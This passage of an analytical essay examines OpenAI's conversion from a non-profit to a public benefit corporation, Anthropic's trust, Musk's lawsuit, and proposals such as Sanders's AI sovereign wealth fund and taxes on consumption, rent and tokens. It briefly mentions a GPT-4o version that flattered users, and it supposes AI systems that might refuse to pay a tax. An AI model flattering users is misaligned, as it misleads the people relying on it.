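Sanders and Schneier would prefer more public oversight, because much of their case for public AI is that it can respond to citizens. Apertus doesn't yet test that claim. For now, its openness offers more control than its public ownership does. A city or company that dislikes one of the charter's principles can retrain the model without asking anyone, if it has the engineers, but most citizens can only use a different chatbot.

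## OpenAI's change from a non-profit laboratory to a company

Swiss taxpayers fund Apertus, so its developers have never had to promise anyone a return. OpenAI also started without investors, as a non-profit funded by donations. By early 2026 investors valued it at $852 billion, although a non-profit still formally controls it. OpenAI is the most direct test of whether non-profit control can survive a laboratory's need for huge amounts of capital.

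### Living on donations

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others announced OpenAI in December 2015. They wanted to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the founding documents, they promised to try to open-source their technology "when applicable". A board of directors had full control, and nobody had a claim on profits.

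OpenAI's promise of openness was weaker than it sounded. In January 2016 Sutskever, who led the research, wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that they didn't have to share the science. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI was a few weeks old and had no investors, so this position was not a response to investor pressure.

Donors had pledged $1 billion, but only about $130 million arrived, roughly $40 million of it from Musk. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, while the total spending of Google's laboratory DeepMind that year was $442 million. The founders began discussing a company that could raise money. Musk wanted to control it and later suggested folding OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. The others refused, and he left the board in February 2018. That December he told them by email that the effort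 needed billions of dollars per year immediately, or they should forget it.

OpenAI needed billions of dollars because it had decided to compete for the lead in AI. It could have stayed a small non-profit like the Allen Institute, which still trains useful models. But OpenAI argued in its 2018 charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AI affected society. To limit the resulting race, it also promised to stop competing with a careful rival and help it if that rival came close to building human-level AI first.

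### A limit on investors' returns

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company under its non-profit. The company could take investors' money and give employees a share of any profits. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. Later investors had lower limits.

The non-profit's board kept control of the company. Only a minority of its directors could have a financial stake, and those directors couldn't vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". But investors and employees now had the first claim on profits, with the non-profit entitled to what was left.

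Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023, without getting a seat on OpenAI's board. OpenAI ran its models on Microsoft's computers.

Limiting investors' returns to 100 times their investment does little to change how they behave. Until they reach the limit, they gain as much from each extra dollar of profit as ordinary shareholders would. The limit determined who would keep an enormous fortune if OpenAI ever made one, but it gave nobody much reason to slow down before then.

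### The board dismisses Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They did not need anyone else's approval, and Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many had been about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion for the company, and Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

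The evidence is mixed on whether financial interests overrode OpenAI's mission when Sam Altman was dismissed and then reinstated, as critics often claim. A law firm hired by OpenAI later concluded that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from concern about safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Some senior staff had worried about Altman's approach to safety, but the directors explained their decision so badly that employees had little reason to side with them. Many employees may have supported Altman simply because they liked working for him.

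OpenAI's directors had the legal right to remove their chief executive, just as the government in Hart and his co-authors' example can dismiss a general, but they couldn't make the removal last once the staff and the main supplier of computing were ready to leave together. A public laboratory could have the same problem if its scientists could easily move to jobs that paid several times as much.

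### Investors ask for ordinary shares

By 2024 OpenAI was raising so much money that investors were less willing to accept a limit on their returns. When it raised $6.6 billion that October, the investors could ask for their money back if it didn't restructure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which would shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year.

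OpenAI's first plan, published in December 2024, would have left the non-profit with shares but no control. Former employees, academics and charities objected. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, also had a say because they enforce charity law. In May 2025, after talks with both, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. A federal court had already refused Musk's request to block the original plan. OpenAI (2026) later told the court that the version it disclosed in September 2025 was "substantially different".

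The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no limit on returns. OpenAI removed the limit because it needed capital, but the non-profit kept control. Two public officials deserve much of the credit for that, because without them the directors would probably have gone ahead with the first plan.

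### Who controls OpenAI now

At the restructuring the Foundation received about 26 percent of the company and Microsoft about 27 percent. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. Both of the large stakes have since shrunk, because OpenAI has sold new shares. It raised $122 billion in early 2026 at the $852 billion valuation, which includes the new money, so the existing owners kept $730 billion of $852 billion. The Foundation's stake fell to about

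26% × 730/852 = 22%,

and Microsoft's to about 23 percent.

In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) explains that a special class of stock, Class N, gives the Foundation almost complete control over who sits on the company's board. The stock also gives the Foundation sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a phrase the company's articles of incorporation don't define. The Foundation would keep these powers even if it sold all its ordinary shares.

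The attorneys general attached conditions to the deal. The company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. The Foundation has a safety committee that can stop the release of a model. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but isn't a board member. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general of major changes to its governance.

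On paper, these powers are stronger than those of most charities that own companies, but the overlap between the two boards weakens them. When the new structure began, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so they were supervising themselves. The attorneys general gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who weren't also on the company's board, and Kolter already counted as one.

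Enforcement from outside is limited too. Under Delaware law, shareholders in a private public benefit corporation must together own at least 2 percent of its shares to sue over its public purpose. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, that is $17 billion worth. If the company were listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth would be enough. Members of the public can't sue on this ground at all, so enforcement falls mainly to the attorneys general. Bracy and her co-author Orson Aguilar, who belong to a coalition of more than 50 groups that has campaigned over the restructuring, say California has confirmed it is still investigating OpenAI.

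### What the non-profit gave up

Before October 2025 the non-profit was entitled to everything above the limits on investors' and employees' returns, but now it has a fixed share of the whole. OpenAI never published the total of these limits, so the table uses an assumed total of $1 trillion. The table does not account for later sales of shares.

| Value of the company | Non-profit's claim with the limits | Non-profit's claim at 26% |
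|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.25 trillion | $0.25 trillion | $0.33 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

With these numbers, the new arrangement is better for the non-profit if the company is worth less than about $1.35 trillion. Above that, the old one was better, and the difference grows as the company's value rises. The Foundation also received a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would make up part of the difference.

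So whether this was a good trade depends on how much AI changes the economy. If OpenAI turns out to be an ordinary large company, the Foundation did well to take shares while it could. But OpenAI's stated aim is to build AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. If it succeeds, the Foundation will have given away most of its claim when sharing the gains would matter most.

### The largest charity in the United States

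The Foundation's first tax filing since the restructuring shows that it started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with $140.2 billion of shares and rights to shares worth another $26.8 billion. That made it the country's largest charity by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. The figures and ranking come from the New York Times's account of the filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

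The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations during 2025, or about 2.5 cents for every $100 of its assets at the end of the year. The comparison is a little unfair, because it received the shares only in late October and can't use shares in an unlisted company to fund grants unless it finds a buyer for them. It approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the eight months to early December 2026 and has paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026), a summary on a Chinese financial news site.

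At that rate the Foundation would commit $1.5 billion a year, or 0.9 percent of its $167 billion. The 5 percent minimum annual payout for American private foundations would come to over $8 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation. The Gates Foundation has roughly half as much money and budgeted $9 billion for 2026.

Defenders of the restructuring argue that it turned $130 million of donations into the largest charitable fortune in the country without any tax increase. The money can go to medical research and to reducing the dangers of AI, two of the Foundation's stated priorities. If OpenAI had stayed a pure non-profit, it would probably have had neither the money nor ChatGPT. This is a strong argument for anyone who cares mainly about how the gains are shared.

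Critics answer that the donors paid for a laboratory that would develop AI without needing a financial return, not for a grant-making foundation. Curing a disease, however much good it did, wouldn't make OpenAI's next model safer. The Foundation is also in an odd position for a safety regulator, because it has a financial interest in the company. If its safety committee stopped a launch and the company's value fell by 5 percent from $852 billion, the Foundation would lose nearly $10 billion, far more than it has ever given away. Its directors wouldn't lose that money personally, though, and the non-profit also had a stake in the profits under the old structure.

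Both readings fit the facts because one concerns the Foundation's claim on the gains and the other its influence over how OpenAI makes them. The Foundation has secured a large claim, but whether it has any independent influence is much less certain.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of breaking the promise to stay a non-profit. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he told the jury "it's not OK to steal a charity". OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations came with no conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. Altman accused Musk, who owned xAI, of trying to hobble a competitor.

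*Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that nine jurors in Oakland unanimously found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing. They reached the verdict in less than two hours, after three weeks of evidence. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely. The claim that Microsoft had helped with the breach also failed, because it depended on the breach claim.

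The verdict form published by The Decoder (2026) shows that the jury answered only the questions about timing. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Musk's dealings with Altman and Brockman had created a charitable trust, or whether the two men had breached one. It would therefore be unfair for OpenAI to cite the result as approval of its restructuring, or for Musk to say that the evidence of a breach went unanswered.

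Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact and she saw substantial evidence for this one. Even if Musk won the appeal, he would only get another chance to argue that there had been a breach.

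Musk was also poorly placed to defend the non-profit, because he had tried to take control of a for-profit OpenAI himself. But members of the public usually have no right to sue a charity they think has abandoned its purpose. Musk had donated $40 million but sued too late, which left only the attorneys general, and they had already accepted the change on conditions.

### The planned share offering

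OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had filed confidential paperwork to sell shares to the public. It said it hadn't decided when to do so and that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes an analyst who thought the company had few other sources of the capital it needed.

In September Altman ruled out an offering in 2026, saying it would be "ill-advised" to go public "given everything happening with safety". A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI developers were moving irresponsibly fast. Garfinkle (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that investors have put more than $180 billion into OpenAI so far. That is almost 1,400 times what donors gave.

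OpenAI now expects to go public in the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that it is trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors were less interested than it had hoped. Altman may have been sincere about safety, but OpenAI also has a financial reason to wait, because it is struggling to raise money at the price it wants.

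Bracy and Aguilar want the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share offerings, to pause OpenAI's share sale or attach conditions to it until the company fully discloses the risks of its structure. Shareholders would be buying into a company whose controlling owner must put a charitable mission ahead of the share price. Bracy and Aguilar say no American charity of this kind has ever taken public a company it controls.

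Denmark has had companies controlled by foundations for decades. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28 percent of the drug maker Novo Nordisk but holds about 77 percent of the votes. In October 2025 it forced out the chair and six other directors after a disagreement, so a foundation can control a listed company in practice. But it was demanding a faster commercial recovery, which other shareholders also wanted. OpenAI's Foundation would need to prevail even when its demands cost shareholders money.

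### Anthropic's trust

Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, so it never had to convert a charity. In 2023 it described a Long-Term Benefit Trust, run by a small group of trustees who own no shares in the company themselves. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets the trustees choose some of the directors. The number they could choose grew in stages as time passed and Anthropic raised more money, and by the spring of 2026 they had chosen four of the seven directors.

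The Trust has no claim on profits, while the OpenAI Foundation has one worth well over $100 billion. If the directors chosen by the trustees delayed a model and Anthropic's value fell, the Trust would lose nothing, so the trustees have less financial reason than the Foundation to oppose a delay. But the Trust also has no fortune to spend on the public, so Anthropic's gains go to its shareholders, except for what they choose to give away.

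A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presents this as a safeguard in case the experiment goes wrong. The precaution is reasonable, but it means the trustees can resist some of the investors and not nearly all of them acting together. At OpenAI, the attorneys general would have to be notified of a comparable change.

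The Trust has not yet publicly overruled Anthropic's managers on an expensive decision. The same pressures are growing at Anthropic, which announced its own move towards a share offering a week before OpenAI did. The trustees would have to rely on staff to carry out an unpopular decision, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023.

### Did OpenAI behave differently as its legal form changed?

If legal form determined conduct, OpenAI's behaviour should have changed most after it created a company in March 2019 and after it restructured in October 2025. Some of its behaviour did change. Within 18 months of creating the company, OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3 and had given Microsoft an exclusive licence to the underlying model. It announced advertisements in ChatGPT three months after the restructuring.

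But much of the change happened at other times. OpenAI first withheld a full model, GPT-2, in February 2019, when it was still publicly just a non-profit, because it feared misuse. In 2023, while the non-profit's board had complete legal control, OpenAI released GPT-4 without revealing its size or training data, citing competition as one reason. That July it promised a fifth of its computing to a team working on how to control future AI, then dissolved the team ten months later. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI also released the version of GPT-4o that flattered users under the old structure.

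In August 2025, under pressure from free Chinese models, OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, so it did not always become more closed.

The need for money and competition from rivals explain the timing of these decisions better than the legal changes do, which look more like results of the same pressures. This supports critics who blame the economic system rather than those who would rely on a better charter. Defenders of markets can point out that without the $180 billion, a billion people wouldn't be using ChatGPT.

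One company's history can't show what would have happened otherwise. A non-profit OpenAI with $10 billion a year from a government might have published more and carried no advertising, or it might have hurried just as much to beat Google. Events could still show that non-profit control can restrain the company, if the Foundation's safety committee blocks a launch that the company badly wants and the staff and investors accept the decision.

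## Sharing the gains through taxes, public funds and shares

OpenAI's restructuring gave a charity well over $100 billion in shares, while the company went on developing AI and looking for investors. Governments could do something similar for whole populations by leaving development to private companies and distributing the proceeds through taxes, public funds or shares. This wouldn't stop chatbots from flattering people or inventing facts, but less of the profit would go to people who already own a lot.

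Redistribution can also cover more of the gains from AI than public or non-profit development would. If most income ends up going to the owners of capital, governments can tax robot factories and power stations as well as AI laboratories.

### How much control people would get

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the main proposals by how much control citizens would have over the capital that produces their income. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI and robots that can do nearly all human work.

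Philanthropy gives people the least control, because the owners can stop giving whenever they like. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he and his co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. But he thought a problem this large would need government action, and suggested progressive taxation, perhaps aimed at AI companies.

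Under a universal basic income, the government pays everyone cash, and people influence the companies only by electing the politicians who tax and regulate them. A sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that holds assets such as shares, also lets the government vote as a shareholder, and it keeps collecting dividends if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital goes further because people own the shares themselves, so politicians don't control the dividends.

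To show how far the idea could go, Trammell and Ho imagine giving every citizen some valuable equipment with a switch that shuts it down. People without jobs could then use the switch to stage something like a strike. They acknowledge that putting switches on critical infrastructure could be extremely dangerous.

Control of AI could matter because payments to the public depend on politics. Democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution, when employers needed workers who could read and who lived close together, which let them organise. If owners no longer need workers, governments might gradually stop supporting people who cannot strike.

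Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic. Rich countries already support many people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. The comparison is imperfect, since workers back pensions partly because they expect to grow old, while robot owners don't expect to need a basic income. But people living on a basic income would make up nearly the whole electorate.

Alaska's experience suggests that payments from a public fund can still depend on politics. The state has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but since 2016 politicians have set the amount instead of following the old formula. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill by U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders, lists payments of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025.

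Trammell and Ho give several reasons why a government might hand out capital instead of paying cash and letting people decide whether to buy shares. People may save too little, and concentrated ownership could give a few people dangerous power over everyone else. A large fund can also invest in private companies that small savers can't reach. Russia's experience supports the worry about saving. In 1992 the government gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies, many people soon sold theirs cheaply, and a small group ended up with much of the country's industry. Some plans for universal basic capital would therefore restrict selling.

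### What to tax as wages shrink

All of these plans except philanthropy need a source of money or shares. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) work out what governments should tax as machines replace more labour, and they divide the change into two stages. In the first, labour becomes less important, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, autonomous AI systems produce most of the output and use much of it for their own purposes.

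Governments now depend heavily on taxing wages. If they raise the rate too far, people work less and revenue falls, so there is a limit to what the tax can bring in:

maximum revenue ÷ output = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the capital share, and ε measures how strongly people cut their work when their take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, a tax on wages could raise at most 52 percent of output when the capital share is 30 percent, but only 18 percent when it is 80 percent, at a tax rate of 91 percent. American taxes of all kinds come to about 25 percent of output, so taxing wages could no longer pay for the present government, let alone a basic income.

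Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumption instead. With a 25 percent sales tax, $100 of savings buys $80 worth of goods. If the saver waits a year and earns 5 percent, the $105 buys $84 worth, so waiting still brings 5 percent more. A 20 percent tax on the return would cut it from 5 to 4 percent a year, leaving the saver with a quarter less after 30 years. A tax on returns takes a larger share the longer people save, which discourages the investment that makes everyone richer. A consumption tax at a constant rate doesn't discourage saving in this way, even though it falls on existing wealth as well as on wages.

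Consumption makes up about two thirds of American income, so a consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5 percent to replace all present taxes. Such a tax can still help the poor if the government pays everyone the same amount from the proceeds. At a rate of 25 percent, someone who spends $20,000 a year pays $5,000 and someone who spends $1 million pays $250,000. If both get $10,000 back, the first gains $5,000 and the second loses $240,000.

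But a billionaire who spends little would pay little consumption tax. Trammell and Patel expect most wealth to end up with people who never tire of accumulating it, and a consumption tax would leave these people with their fortunes and the power that comes with them. Korinek and Lockwood accept some tax on ordinary returns on capital where a consumption tax reaches its limits, mainly because people can evade it or avoid it by doing more for themselves at home.

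They are much keener on taxing rent, because the government can take most of it without changing what a company does. The same applies to things nobody can make more of, such as land, radio frequencies and some unique datasets.

Rent is hard to distinguish from a reward for risk. Suppose investors put $1 billion into each of ten start-ups, nine fail, and the tenth pays back $12 billion. The tenth investment seems to have earned $11 billion in rent, but the investors as a group made only $2 billion on their $10 billion. A 90 percent tax on that $11 billion would leave the group with $2.1 billion, and few of them would invest again. It would be similarly hard to tell how much of Nvidia's profit is rent.

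### When AI's owners stop spending

In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, taxing consumption also fails because people consume hardly any of the output. This could happen even without rogue machines, if a few owners who already have everything they want let their AI systems reinvest almost all the profits.

The model for this stage has AI owning all the capital, while people live on a yearly tax at rate τ on that capital. A higher tax gives people more now but leaves less capital to grow. Let β be how much people value satisfaction a year from now compared with satisfaction today, and suppose each doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction. People's total satisfaction over time is then

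ln τ / (1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)² + a constant.

The first term is the benefit of taking more each year, and the second is the cost of slower growth. The best balance is

τ = 1 − β,

which is 4 percent a year if β is 0.96. This is 4 percent of the whole stock of capital, and not just of the income from it.

Suppose the capital starts at $100 trillion and grows by 20 percent a year before tax. A 4 percent tax brings in $4.8 trillion in the first year and a 10 percent tax brings in $12 trillion. But the capital grows by about 15 percent a year under the lower tax and by 8 percent under the higher one, so after 15 years the lower tax brings in more each year.

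The 4 percent figure is less certain than the reasoning behind it. If each doubling of income gives people less satisfaction than the last, they should take more now, and Korinek and Lockwood calculate a rate of 11 percent for this example. The model also assumes that the AI systems or their owners will pay the tax, and they might not if they controlled nearly all the wealth.

### Robots, chips and tokens

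Korinek and Lockwood judge taxes on AI by who pays them. They would mostly keep taxes on robots or computing hardware for the second stage, because these taxes make productive equipment more expensive. A tax on tokens can work in the first stage if only consumers pay it. If a hospital pays it too, the hospital uses less AI than it should and treatment costs more.

They make an exception for a tax on machines that replace workers, which can encourage inventors to build machines that help workers instead. This tax is useful only until human labour has lost most of its value.

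A token tax that exempted businesses would raise very little at present. Consumers worldwide were expected to spend $14.2 billion on the main American chatbots in 2025. A 10% tax on all of that spending would raise about $1.4 billion, or about $4 for each of America's 340 million people. To raise more, lawmakers would have to tax businesses and accept the resulting damage, or wait for consumers to spend more.

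*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a proposal by American lawmakers to tax AI tokens and spend the revenue on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care if AI causes mass unemployment. Senator Mark Kelly wants to tax technology companies to pay for an "AI Horizon Fund" that would address job losses (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*, 2026).

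Taxing data centres might be popular. Weidinger (2026), in *Will New Taxes on Data Centers Pay for Expanded Benefits?*, counts 47 ballot measures on data centres in the United States this year, most of which aim to restrict construction. Harwood, a tiny town in North Dakota, was the only place where voters chose to allow it. But these votes were about buildings near people's homes, so we can't infer much from them about how voters would like to share AI's profits.

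### Half of every large AI company

Sanders's bill would give the public shares instead of tax revenue. A company that took in more than $200 million a year from AI would have to issue new shares until the Treasury held half of its stock. The bill covers data centres, AI chips and advanced robots, as well as models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia would therefore have to issue shares too, which matters because so much of the industry's profit comes from chips.

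Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that the shares would be worth $7 trillion. The bill sets the yearly payout at 5 percent, or $350 billion, which is just over $1,000 per person. Norway planned to spend about 4 percent of its oil fund each year until 2017, when it lowered the figure to 3 percent. A 4 percent payout from Sanders's fund would be

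$7 trillion × 0.04 ÷ 340 million people = about $820 per person.

The table uses the same 4 percent for other stakes and prices.

| Public stake | Value | Yearly payment per American |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the large AI companies | $7 trillion | $820 |
| The same, if share prices halve | $3.5 trillion | $410 |
| 5 percent of the large AI companies | $0.7 trillion | $82 |
| 5 percent of OpenAI | $43 billion | $5 |

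Eight hundred dollars would help many families, but it would not replace a wage. The fund would have to become many times larger before people could live on its payments, which could happen only if AI grew to dominate the economy. Korinek and Lockwood favour public shareholdings because they work as insurance, paying little if AI disappoints and a lot if it makes most labour worthless.

It is unclear where the cash would come from. The bill doesn't require the fund to sell shares to make its payments, and fast-growing companies pay small dividends. To give the fund $350 billion in dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total, since private shareholders own the other half. That is more than twice Nvidia's operating profit at its latest rate, and Anthropic is still reporting losses.

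Some of the money would also come from ordinary savers. Someone with $20,000 of AI shares in a retirement account would lose $10,000, and payments of $820 a year would take about twelve years to make up the loss. But the poorer half of Americans own only 1 percent of publicly traded shares, so most of them would gain more than they lost.

Investors could also complain of double taxation. If a company makes $100 and pays it all out, corporate tax takes $21, and the tax on dividends takes up to $19 more. Under the bill, the fund would take half of the $79 left after corporate tax, raising the public's total share from about $40 to $70. Governments routinely tax the same income twice, so it is more useful to ask whether the new total would discourage investment.

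Giving a public fund half of a company's shares might not discourage the company from investing its own profits. If Nvidia spent $100 million on a new factory instead of paying dividends, the fund would give up half of that money and later receive half of the returns. Private shareholders would also bear half of the cost and receive half of the returns, so a factory that was worth building without the fund would still be worth building.

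Companies that sell new shares would be much worse off. The bill would impose the tax again whenever a company issued more stock, including stock for employees, even though Sanders calls it "one-time". If OpenAI raised $10 billion from new investors, it would have to give the fund shares worth another $10 billion. The existing private owners would gain only if the new money raised the company's value by more than $20 billion. The bill would therefore burden laboratories that depend on investors more heavily than rich companies such as Google. OpenAI could borrow instead, but that would make it more likely to go bankrupt.

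In Korinek and Lockwood's theory, a surprise one-time levy on existing capital does no damage to later investment if everyone believes it will never happen again, but investors have little reason to believe that. A government could avoid this problem by buying the shares instead. But if it borrowed $7 trillion at 4 percent interest to do so, the interest would use up the whole $280 billion payout.

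### Who would use the votes

Besides sharing money, the bill would give the fund half the votes in each company. The president would nominate a seven-member commission from lists supplied by leaders in Congress, and the commission would cast these votes and choose people for the companies' boards. Those board members would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety and other public goals, even at shareholders' expense.

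The bill would give the Treasury half of every class of stock, apparently including the special shares through which the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trustees choose directors. That would weaken these existing safeguards, although the bill would also add new ones.

It has strict rules against personal conflicts of interest. Commissioners couldn't own shares in AI companies, couldn't have worked for one in the previous two years and couldn't join one for five years afterwards. But these rules don't remove the government's own conflict. If a safety regulation cut AI companies' value by 10 percent, the fund would lose $700 billion, the yearly payment would fall by about $100 per person, and voters might punish the politicians responsible.

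A government that taxes profits at 21 percent already faces a milder form of that conflict, because it loses money when profits fall. The conflict is milder because people notice a drop in corporate tax revenue far less than they would notice a smaller cheque.

The fund would also own half of every competitor, so it would earn more if they stopped undercutting one another's prices. The bill bars the commission from coordinating rivals' competitive conduct. This protects customers, but it could also stop the commission from telling all the companies to slow down together for safety. Being able to do that is one of the best arguments for giving them a common owner. Sanders says the public must be able to slow AI down, but his bill makes that harder than it needs to be.

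Another provision gives companies such as Google and Amazon 90 days to separate their AI businesses from their other businesses. AT&T needed two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so in 1982.

### If share prices fall

Sanders's office answers worries about falling share prices by promising that "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". That is only partly right. Taxpayers would have paid nothing for the shares, so they couldn't lose an investment. But the fund would bear half of any fall in the companies' value, and people who had come to rely on the payments would get less.

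Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that a government with so much at stake would have an incentive never to let the companies fail. The bill bars the fund from rescuing insolvent companies, but Congress could still rescue them with other money. Senator Adam Schiff plans a resolution against bailing out AI investors, according to Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026). Such a resolution would not bind a later Congress, which would have to decide on a bailout during a crash, while 340 million people were expecting a payment.

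The $7 trillion estimate also uses share prices from before the bill. Investors would pay less for companies that had to give away shares whenever they raised money and whose directors could put other goals ahead of profit. The fund would probably start out worth less than Sanders expects.

None of this is likely to happen soon. The Senate sent the bill to its Finance Committee on 18 June 2026, the day Sanders introduced it, and FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026) lists no action since. The bill will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Mollenkamp's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged it unlikely to become law under Republicans.

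### Smaller offers from the president and the companies

President Trump has shown interest in a smaller stake. On 5 June he described government shareholdings in AI companies as a possible "partnership with the American public" and said officials would study the idea, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). He had ordered a plan for a national sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but more than a year later the fund didn't exist. His administration has taken stakes in Intel and IBM. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) points out that no legal mechanism existed for giving Americans shares in a company like OpenAI.

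In an April 2026 policy paper quoted in Sanders's bill, OpenAI called for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen, including those with no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, the company has offered to donate between 1 and 5 percent of its shares, after more than a year of talks with White House officials. Anthropic has also suggested a sovereign wealth fund, partly to "shape the sector's behavior".

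Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies making these offers want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. Five percent of OpenAI was worth $43 billion at its $852 billion valuation. A regulation that cut the company's value by 10 percent would cost its owners $85 billion, so giving away the stake could save them money if it made such a rule much less likely. Each member of the public would get about $5 a year.

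In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which a company promises in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever exceed a large fraction of the world's output, such as 1 percent. Signing costs little because such profits are so unlikely. One percent of world output is about $1.2 trillion a year, and even Nvidia's operating profit is running at only about $310 billion.

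Unlike a tax, a windfall clause depends on the company's continued goodwill, and the company has the most reason to escape the clause once its profits are large enough to trigger it. OpenAI's limit on investors' returns was a similar promise, and OpenAI dropped it when investors objected.

### Companies that leave, and people elsewhere

Critics of the Sanders bill told The Center Square that it would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and push them offshore. The bill tries to prevent such moves. An AI company that reorganised under a foreign parent would usually still be American in law if its old shareholders owned more than half of the new parent. It would also count as American if its managers and a quarter of its staff, assets or income stayed in the United States.

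These rules would make it hard for OpenAI to move its legal home abroad, but they can't stop its engineers from starting a new company in London or Singapore. The bill covers "any corporation" in the AI business, but Congress could hardly make Alibaba issue shares to the US Treasury. A consumption tax is harder to escape because it applies where the customers live, wherever the company is based.

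The bill would pay only people in the United States, so people in countries without large AI companies would receive no payments, even though its findings state that AI draws on the collective knowledge of humanity and must benefit humanity. If the fund shared $280 billion among everyone in the world, each person would receive about $34 a year. Americans would receive that instead of $820, which helps explain why no senator has proposed sharing the fund worldwide.

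Governments outside the United States can collect some of the gains from AI without waiting for it to share them. Kenya, for example, charges 16 percent value-added tax on foreign digital services, which raises $3.20 on a $20 chatbot subscription. Governments with savings can also buy shares in AI companies, as Norway's oil fund does. But Kenya has no oil fund, and a tax on subscriptions would do little for a Kenyan call centre that lost its American clients to a chatbot.
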